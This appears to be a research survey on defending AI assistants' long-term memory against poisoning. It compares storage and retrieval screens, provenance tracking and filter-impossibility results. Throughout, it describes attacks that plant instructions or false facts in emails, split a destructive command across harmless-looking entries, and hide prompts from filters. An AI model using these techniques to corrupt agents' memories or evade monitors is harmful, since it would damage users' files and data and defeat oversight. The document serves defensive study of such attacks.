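In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured how well screening memory entries one at a time stops attacks contained in a single entry. They set up five memory systems as office assistants that handled email and calendars, and ran each with four language models. In each of 16 scenarios, a message carried one harmful entry. Without a defence, the assistants stored it about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

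Torres and colleagues then tried three policies for deciding what to store:

- The basic policy asks a language model whether the candidate entry will be useful, and accepts a yes or no.
- The middle policy asks the model to score the entry's origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and a fixed formula makes the decision.
- The strict policy uses a checklist of seven points, including the potential for harm, the source and any contradiction with other memories. Fixed rules reject low scores. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

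A retrieval screen could also check each entry that the search returns and drop it if it is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or contains instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

The basic policy stored about 97% of the harmful entries with GPT-5.4-mini. The strict policy stored an average of 15% of them across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. With both the strict policy and the retrieval screen, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models and about 20% on Llama. The assistants' answers became only slightly less accurate.

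These are large improvements, but the attackers in the tests did not adapt to the defences, and every attack fitted into one message. Torres and colleagues leave several simultaneous payloads to future work. Their results support screening each entry for complete attacks, but don't show whether this works against attacks split across entries.

Screening also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking, which is nearly all the time. Bhowmik measured them for four simple defences on five long conversations from a public dataset, with 750 turns and 255 questions in each of three runs. None of the text was malicious, so everything a defence blocked was a false alarm. The extra text is measured in tokens, the short units that language models process.

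| Defence | What it judges | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | Each turn before storage | 0 of 2,250 | 0% |
| Check that the turn came from the user | Each turn before storage | 0 of 2,250 | 0% |
| Language model looks for suspicious turns | Each turn before storage | 9 of 2,250 (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Language model looks for untrustworthy memories | Each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 (2.2%) | 3.0% |

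The source check could not have raised a false alarm, because the system treated every turn as the user's. No defence measurably reduced answer accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of a point or two.

The retrieval screen blocked many memories unnecessarily, but accuracy did not reflect this. The screen withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. When an annotator reviewed 50 of the blocked memories, with Bhowmik settling the unclear cases, only two blocks were justified. Bhowmik suggests that the screen erred because it judged a short extract without the question or the conversation the extract came from, and proposes supplying both, but has not tested this. Memory entries are evidently hard to judge in isolation, even in benign traffic.

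### Judging entries together

The counterpart of rebuilding a stream before searching it is joint screening, which would judge the nickname and the Friday instruction as a group.

The most direct evidence that assistants need to judge stored records jointly comes from MemPoison, a 2026 benchmark. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) summarises its finding that filters applied before storage let through records that became harmful only when the system retrieved them together. *FragBench* (2026) studies a related problem, in which users divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and make them in separate sessions. It represents the requests as a graph and looks for patterns across sessions, which is one way to judge pieces jointly. In *FragBench*, however, the user is the attacker, and the pieces are requests rather than stored memories.

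How much computation joint screening takes depends on when it happens. If an assistant adds one entry to a store of 1,000, the new entry can form 1,000 pairs with the existing ones and 499,500 groups of three. A screen cannot use a language model to examine all of these combinations every time the assistant adds an entry. Handley and colleagues met a similar combinatorial explosion when they considered having a monitor follow every possible interpretation of a packet stream.

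A screen that runs at retrieval can check a much smaller group of memories together. Bhowmik's system retrieved ten memories for each question, and a screen could read all ten in one prompt. That would take 255 model calls per run instead of the 2,550 that Bhowmik's retrieval screen made by judging each memory separately, though each call would be longer. The screen would also read the same combination that the assistant is about to use. However, it would act only after the harmful entries had entered the store, and it would have to catch the combination every time it was retrieved.

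A screen could instead put much of the store into one long prompt, but detectors can perform badly on long inputs. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that ran to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. For six of the detectors, the table gives the range of results across the four document types, with 100 synthetic documents of each type.

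| Detector | Innocent documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 100% |

Most of these detectors either flagged a large share of the innocent documents or missed a large share of the attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried cutting each document into fixed-size segments, running the detector on each segment separately, and counting the document as malicious if the detector flagged any of them.

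Splitting a document into short segments keeps an injected instruction from getting lost in a long text, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of innocent segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of innocent documents with 20 segments. Short segments also bring back the original weakness of packet inspection, because an attack can be split across segments. Overlapping the segments would help catch an attack whose pieces are next to each other, but not one whose pieces are pages apart.

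Liu and colleagues studied documents that each contained one complete injected instruction, and ten short memories together are far shorter than a résumé or a paper, so their results are a concern mainly for screens that read a whole store at once. No one has yet tested how accurately a model can judge ten retrieved memories as a group.

### Testing the memory system in use

A monitor's settings have to match the host it protects, and memory systems vary just as hosts do. Some save extracted facts, some link notes together, and some build graphs of people and things.

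Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. They built 155 sequences of tasks, each spread over several sessions, in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They added one harmful instruction to something the assistant read, usually in the first session, and checked whether the system stored it, whether later searches returned it and whether the assistant acted on it. The table gives the results for the 93 sequences that stayed in one setting, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The last column shows the results after another model refined the harmful text for each memory system.

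| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, but it affected only 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. In one banking run, Graphiti kept the exact text of the instruction, but its search returned only related facts that did not include it. A test that checked only what the systems stored would have rated Graphiti as badly as A-MEM.

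The ranking of the systems also changed with the conditions. Letta was the most affected in the last column. The instruction affected about 15% of Letta's later tasks when the tasks came from all four settings, and none when the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. Memora did worst with the fuller memory. Only 5% of its later tasks were affected, but they were spread over 45% of the runs. Using a different language model changed the ranking again.

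Torres and colleagues found a similar reversal between kinds of attack. ExpeL, which stores examples of past actions instead of facts, was the least likely to act on the harmful memories they tested. But it followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safety result from one memory system, or from an empty store, holds for another.

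Yang and colleagues used one harmful input per run and left multiple inputs and defences to future work. A system that links related notes might bring two complementary pieces together more often than one that stores facts separately, but their tests could not show this.

### Storing entries in a restricted form

The closest equivalent of a normalizer for memory would be to store entries in fixed fields, so that both the screen and the assistant can identify each entry's type.

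Torres and colleagues' middle policy goes part of the way, by labelling each entry with a type and a source. It scores the type from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and the origin from 0 for unknown to 1 for a statement by the user. It then calculates

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email, whose origin scores 0.2, gets 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. A fact always gets 0, whoever sent it. The policy would therefore see no danger in the nickname "the attic", although the nickname determines which folder a later instruction empties.

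The labels alone helped only a little. With Gemini, the middle policy still stored 70 to 84% of harmful entries, and with DeepSeek it was no better than the basic policy. The strict policy did far better, but it also added a direct score for potential harm and a second model, so its success is weak evidence about the labels. Once Torres and colleagues added the retrieval screen, which could use the labels, the basic and middle policies performed about equally well.

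In all these tests, the entry remained ordinary text with labels attached. A stricter store might allow a nickname record to contain only a name and a folder's location. Before the assistant deleted anything, a program could replace "the attic" with that location and ask the user to approve the result. This should work for entries that fit the available fields, but the store would reject or distort the many that don't. None of these studies tested such a store against split attacks.

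### Keeping provenance through summaries

However often routers split a fragment, each piece has an offset that gives its place in the original packet, but a summary of an email has no link to the original unless the memory system adds one. Once the assistant has rewritten an outsider's text in its own words, the result looks like one of the assistant's own notes.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records where each memory entry came from. Each entry has a digital signature showing who wrote it and a list of the "parent" entries that were in the model's context when the entry was created. Each parent link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the new entry. Each entry also has a trust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for text from outside. A new entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold.

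If the assistant summarises a level 3 outside document, and the link between the document and the summary has a weight of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.3, the summary also gets level 3. The assistant can still use the summary to answer questions. But if it would rely on the summary to justify a sensitive action, such as sending money or deleting files, a gate blocks the action or asks the user.

Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures alone stopped one, because the other two reached the store as properly signed entries. The full system, MemLineage, stopped all three. The script fixed the assistant's behaviour in advance, so these results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. In a small trial with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials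 and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it in any trial. Writing or checking entries took less than a millisecond.

This approach is especially attractive for split attacks, because the gate checks where each entry came from and doesn't need to recognise what the entries mean together. If the nickname and the Friday instruction both came from outside emails, the gate could stop the deletion even though each had looked harmless. This is again an inference, since the scripted test of rewritten text followed a chain from a single source.

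The protection depends on complete records. Ouyang and Hou show that it fails if the system omits a parent or gives its link too low a weight. It can also fade over repeated summaries. In one of their schedules, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, so after *K* steps it is 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1):

| Summary | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

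With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses the warning and counts as trusted. Stricter settings close these gaps, but the setting for missing parents also blocked one of four legitimate tasks. Blocking every sensitive action whenever outside text is present stopped all 13 legitimate actions in a test. Checking the source of each detail separately, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine of them.

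A system that has no record of where its text came from can try to reconstruct one. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a checker that compares an assistant's proposed action with the text it has read. One stage measures how much wording the two share in the same order, and the next compares their meaning, in case the assistant has paraphrased or translated the source. The checker works without support from the memory system, but it relies on a similarity threshold, so it can link unrelated texts or miss a distant paraphrase.

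### Planning for long gaps between writes

Assistant memory avoids part of the timeout problem that monitors have, because the store is supposed to keep the earlier piece. But if the nickname arrives in March and the Friday instruction in April, a screen that checks only the current session never examines them together.

Old entries can keep their influence. In Yang and colleagues' longest sequences, which ran to 60 sessions, the harmful instruction affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems. But in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps some memories permanently in the prompt. MemLineage carried its warnings from one session to the next, and blocked an action in the second session that was based on a summary from the first.

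A screen can also take earlier suspicious inputs into account. Munirathinam's detector does this by keeping a running score for each source. In one test, ten inputs that each fell just short of the threshold caused it to block a later input that looked even less suspicious. But this method works only if the early pieces look at least slightly suspicious, and a folder's nickname would not.

All these gaps run from one harmful input to its later use. None of the studies measured the gap between two complementary writes, and they counted time in sessions, not in days or months. The length of that gap should matter least when screening happens at retrieval, because both entries are then in the prompt regardless of age. A screen that acts before storage has to search the older entries for any that the new one might complete, and there are no sequence numbers to link them, so any match is a guess.

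## Where does the comparison between packets and stored sentences fail?

A monitor can rebuild a split request because each packet's header contains numbers that show where its data belongs. Stored sentences have no such numbers. Suppose an assistant has saved three entries on different days:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "The attic" is the Archive folder. |
| B | "The attic" is the Scratch folder. |
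| C | Empty the attic every Friday. |

Each entry is harmless alone. The Friday chore in C empties Scratch, which holds only temporary files, if B is the newer definition of the nickname, but it empties the user's Archive if A is newer. If a search returns A and C but misses B, the assistant will empty Archive even if the user changed the nickname months ago. C doesn't matter if the user only asks where the old tax returns are.

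### What packets have and sentences lack

| What a monitor uses | In packets | In memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| A key that shows which pieces belong together | Addresses and port numbers, or a fragment's identification number | At most the user's account |
| A position for each piece | Sequence number or offset | At most the date of writing |
| A mark of completion | More Fragments flag, or the messages that close a connection | None |
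| A written rule for combining pieces | The IP and TCP standards, except for conflicting overlaps | None |
| A known pattern to look for | A signature such as "phf" | Known attack phrases, but no pattern for harm that arises from a combination |

The user's account separates one person's entries from everyone else's, but a store can hold thousands of entries on unrelated matters, and only the word "attic" connects A with C. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a defence depends on a key. Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied attackers who divide a harmful task into permissible requests to an AI service. For a fixed attack without retries, they proved that a useful defence is possible if innocent requests fall into lasting, recognisable groups, but not if every group is new and looks like the others. In their tests, none of ten policies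 stopped the attacks while wrongly refusing at most 1% of innocent requests for the same capabilities. Assistant memory is easier to defend in one respect, because all the pieces end up in one user's store.

A date shows when the assistant wrote an entry, but not how it relates to the others. Using the newer definition makes sense for A and B, unless B describes a different computer. Order can matter even when every statement is true. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes how a selected sequence of true statements can lead a model to a false conclusion, so checking each statement against the facts would reveal no errors.

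Omissions are hard to notice among stored sentences because nothing marks a set of them as complete. In Clark's algorithm, a packet has a hole at the end until the last fragment arrives, and a missing TCP segment leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. But when a search returns sentences A and C without B, the two make a complete instruction, and nothing in them suggests that B would change it.

There is also no written rule for what stored sentences mean together, whereas byte 1014 follows byte 1013 on every host. If a fourth entry said "Keep everything until the audit is over", the assistant would have to judge whether this applied to the attic and whether the audit had ended.

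Finally, a monitor can search a finished stream for "phf" because someone has already identified that string as part of an attack. The harm in A and C is the loss of files the user wanted to keep. But another user might have a backup and want the folder emptied, and for them the same two sentences would be a useful reminder. A screen would therefore need information about the user's files and wishes as well as the text.

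### How many combinations are there?

The monitor uses the addresses and port numbers in a TCP segment to find the one connection record it belongs to, and so doesn't have to compare the segment with the data from every other connection.

Without a key, a screen might have to try the entries in different combinations. A store of 1,000 entries contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. If a language model took a tenth of a second to judge each combination, it would need about 14 hours for the pairs and 192 days for the triples. Each triple can be arranged in six orders, so counting each order separately raises the number of triples to 997,002,000.

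An attacker can also use more than three pieces. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which attacks that split a harmful aim among innocuous memory entries succeeded 43.8% of the time with two entries and 77.1% with six. Checking every group of six in a store of a thousand entries would mean checking about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ groups. In the same study, having a language model audit the entries reduced the success of split attacks by only 3.7%, while defences reduced the success of other attacks by 75 to 100%. These results are much more direct evidence against screening entries one at a time than the analogy with packets is.

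A screen can save work by comparing a new entry only with those closest to it in meaning. But it can then miss a harmful combination, such as a folder's nickname and a weekly chore, because the two entries may not be close in meaning. Unlike grouping packets by port number, searching by meaning doesn't guarantee that everything outside the group is irrelevant.

### A combination that does not exist yet

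C may not exist yet when the assistant saves A. Even when both are in the store, the assistant may never retrieve them together. In Yang and colleagues' notation, the retrieved text depends on the user's new request and on the store as the previous session left it, and each session may merge or rewrite entries before the next. A screen that runs when the assistant saves A has access to neither the later request nor the later store.

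*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that the effect of a stored entry depends on both the later request and the model. In tests of assistants that take actions, searches returned a harmful memory 94 to 98% of the time when the new request was close to the attacker's goal, but only 13 to 18% when it was distant. Once a related request had brought up the memory, it affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60% of cases and Gemini 3.1 in 89%. A developer who replaced one model with the other could therefore change an entry's effect without editing the entry.

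An administrator can repeat the same tests on a host after each update, but a developer can't test a memory entry against every request the user might make next year.

Giovanny and colleagues formalize this as a limit on what checking fragments separately can detect. Whether a model accepts a false claim depends on what it infers from the whole prompt, which no single fragment determines. Fragments that each pass a check can therefore still lead the model to accept the claim when combined.

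They tested this with three checks. One compared the stored conversation with a hash to detect changes, another verified the recorded source of each piece, and a third looked for instructions to treat a claim as true. None of them raised an alert in 120 sessions with split attacks. This result is not very surprising, because the researchers built the fragments to pass, and none of the checks interpreted several fragments together.

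Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the false claim in 19.5% of replies with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM-4.5-Air accepted it in 17.7% of replies with six fragments. Another method, which used a forged record of earlier reasoning, passed the checks but had no effect on either model.

### Forbidden content made of permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that improving a filter cannot remove some of its limits. They define a filter as a function that passes a permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They give several reasons why no filter can do this reliably when a text's meaning determines whether it is permitted.

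Their first argument concerns text that describes a program. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a filter that judged every program correctly would settle the conjecture.

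The theorem assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. They point out, though, that judging programs is hard in practice too.

A second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow any instruction to encode its answer, and that the user may know how to decode it while the filter doesn't. Any harmless text could then be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that must treat a text and its encoded version alike has to permit everything or nothing. This is less of a problem for memory, because the developer's own assistant reads the entries. The developer can test how the assistant responds to an entry, even if the response is hard to predict from the entry itself.

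The third argument is the closest to packet splitting. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a "mosaic prompt", a user asks for permitted parts in separate conversations and combines the answers. They write the forbidden whole as

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ})

where each *e* is a permitted part and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that checks one answer at a time has neither the other parts nor *S*, so even a perfect judgment of each answer would not prevent the user from building *w*.

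This requires the user to know the structure and how to request the parts. A model that can write single letters can supply the parts of any text, but a user who can arrange those letters into a secret must already know the secret. Glukhov and colleagues also left out filters that consider several inputs and outputs together. They expected such filters to remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts, but said their strict result about encoded answers would not apply.

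In assistant memory, the system itself combines the parts. Glukhov and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a tool such as an email program might combine permitted outputs into a forbidden action. Chang and colleagues also distinguish a mosaic prompt, whose pieces the user combines outside the system, from a multi-payload injection, whose pieces the assistant combines during an ordinary task.

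A joint screen at retrieval would therefore receive both A and C, along with the user's request. This removes one obstacle in the 2023 argument, that the filter has no access to the other parts. The screen must still determine *S*, which for an assistant is whatever the model infers from the text.

### Replies since 2023

According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), if a model can produce every finite text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and no permitted ones if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

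If texts have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no general method for constructing it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average number of errors, and a filter could make infinitely many mistakes on texts that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues add that one of their proofs assumes an idealised reader that runs every encoded program exactly and without limits, unlike an assistant reading documents. They do not analyse mosaic prompts.

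They also show that even when a check on text cannot be exact, a program can enforce a policy exactly if the policy lists the forbidden actions and the program can observe and stop each one. The program doesn't have to predict anything from the text. In the attic example, a developer could make the assistant ask before deleting any folder, and that rule would work whichever entries led to the deletion. But "never delete a folder the user still wants" could not be enforced exactly this way, because the action alone doesn't show what the user wants.

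According to Pérez-Acle, a time limit makes any of these rules checkable, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must use almost the whole limit on some programs, so it saves little time. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, these difficult cases were unusual and had to be constructed deliberately. They are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker could write one on purpose.

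*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a different limit. For some language models, there are harmful prompts that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the hidden instruction, but the filter does not.

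The proof assumes that such puzzles are secure and uses a model built to look for them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, so the result does not show that ordinary assistants have the same weakness. It does rule out a general guarantee when a smaller model screens memory for a larger one.

To address the problem of combined answers, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limits on how much forbidden information a user can infer from a set of them. Its method adds randomness to the replies, which become less useful as the protection gets stronger. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) accepts that a filter cannot detect the misuse of combined answers from single prompts and argues for detection across separate conversations. Both papers concern users who misuse a model, so they apply only indirectly to outsiders who plant memories.

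### False memories with nothing to detect

Some harmful entries don't need to be split. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to the memory of Aegis, an open-source system for AI assistants. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false statement was that they had 15. The statement contained no instruction, unusual wording or hidden text.

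The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers in long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store. All 360 passed the screen that Aegis applies before storage.

The screen was not simply weak. It checks the format of an entry, looks for passwords and other secrets, searches for known attack phrases, and can ask a language model for a judgment. In a separate test, it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged 3.5% of innocent sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's summary gives 1.5%, which is the rate without the language model.)

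The assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system retrieved 15 memories per question, including, on average, all three false ones (20%). A false memory ranked first for every question, partly because its wording resembled the question.

Karunanidhi argues that no screen can recognise a false statement from its text alone. "You have 15 playlists" looks the same whether it is true or false. A screen with access to the right number could reject a wrong one, but then the stored memory would be almost redundant. Checking the statement requires evidence from outside the text, such as the user's Spotify account.

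Joining the entries does not supply that evidence. If the store also contains the true number, screening the entries together may reveal that 15 and 20 conflict. But legitimate memories also conflict, because people add and delete playlists. The false number appeared in three memories per question, so a majority vote could easily favour it. And if the user never mentioned the true number, there is no conflict to find. Checking that nobody has altered an entry doesn't help either, because a system can correctly store and sign a false statement, as Giovanny and colleagues point out.

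Aegis had a second defence, which gave memories from trusted sources a higher rank. It scored each memory partly by its similarity to the question and partly by its source. A trusted memory stayed ahead of an untrusted one as long as the latter's advantage in similarity was less than

0.7 × source weight / similarity weight

With the original weights, the margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so they usually ranked first. Karunanidhi then raised the source weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

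| What the store contained | Source weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False memories from untrusted sources | Off | 30.0% |
| False memories from untrusted sources | 0.15 | 31.7% |
| False memories from untrusted sources | 0.35 | 47.5% |
| True answers from untrusted sources, no false memories | Off | 85.8% |
| True answers from untrusted sources, no false memories | 0.35 | 4.2% |

The higher weight helped against false memories but almost completely hid true answers that came from untrusted sources. The last two rows are an extreme case because every answer in them came from an untrusted source. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted memories in each search instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this.

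The study tested only one memory system, and its attacker made a single attempt without adapting to the defences, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The argument about falsehood does not depend on the particular screen, but the fall from 85% to 30% might be larger or smaller in another system.

### Overlapping packets have no single answer either

One objection to this contrast is that packets do not always have a canonical reassembly, a single result that fixed rules determine for a given set of pieces. When "00CK" and "ATTA" overlap, one host reassembles them as "ATTACK" and another as "AT00CK". Similarly, entries A and B both define "the attic", and the result depends on which definition takes precedence.

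The objection is correct about overlaps, but the uncertainty there is much narrower than with stored sentences. It affects only the byte positions covered by more than one piece, which the sequence numbers identify exactly. A monitor that can't tell which version the host kept can still report the conflict, and a normalizer can remove it. Researchers can also test how a host treats every arrangement of three pieces, but nobody can list every way three sentences might affect each other.

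The similarity does suggest a way to make part of a memory store more predictable. If nicknames had their own field, and a new definition always replaced the old one, A and B would have a canonical result. That rule would not settle what "empty" means in C, or whether a later remark about an audit suspends the chore.

### Can a capable model work out the joint meaning?

People and language models understand a set of notes without sequence numbers. If an assistant can work out that A and C together mean emptying Archive, a screen built on the same model should be able to do so too. This is a stronger objection because a screen needs only to recognise the dangerous combinations, not a rule that gives every set of sentences one meaning.

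In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a standard monitor caught nearly every attack whose steps appeared in a single context, with a modest rate of false alarms. It caught only 20% of attacks that divided the steps among separate AI agents and user accounts. The tasks and attack methods also differed, so separation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a model can often recognise a harmful combination when it has all the pieces, as it would in a check after retrieval.

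*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents will introduce a security flaw when they receive the work in three stages. Having all the pieces in one place was not enough to prevent this. Giving the agents their full memory of the earlier stages removed only about half of the extra risk from splitting the work. The attack success rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3 Codex but by only 2.0 for GPT-5.4, which still produced the flaw 59.8% of the time. These agents were trying to complete the work, and a separate model instructed to look for danger might do better.

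A screen that uses a different model from the assistant may also interpret the same entries differently, much as a monitor may apply the wrong host's reassembly policy. Using the same model reduces this risk, but Giovanny and colleagues point out that running a model on a harmful prompt to decide whether the prompt is safe exposes the checker to the same attack. A trial run without access to files or email would limit the damage, and an ordinary program could then inspect the action the model proposed. In the attic example, that program would find a request to delete Archive without working out how A, B and C fit together.
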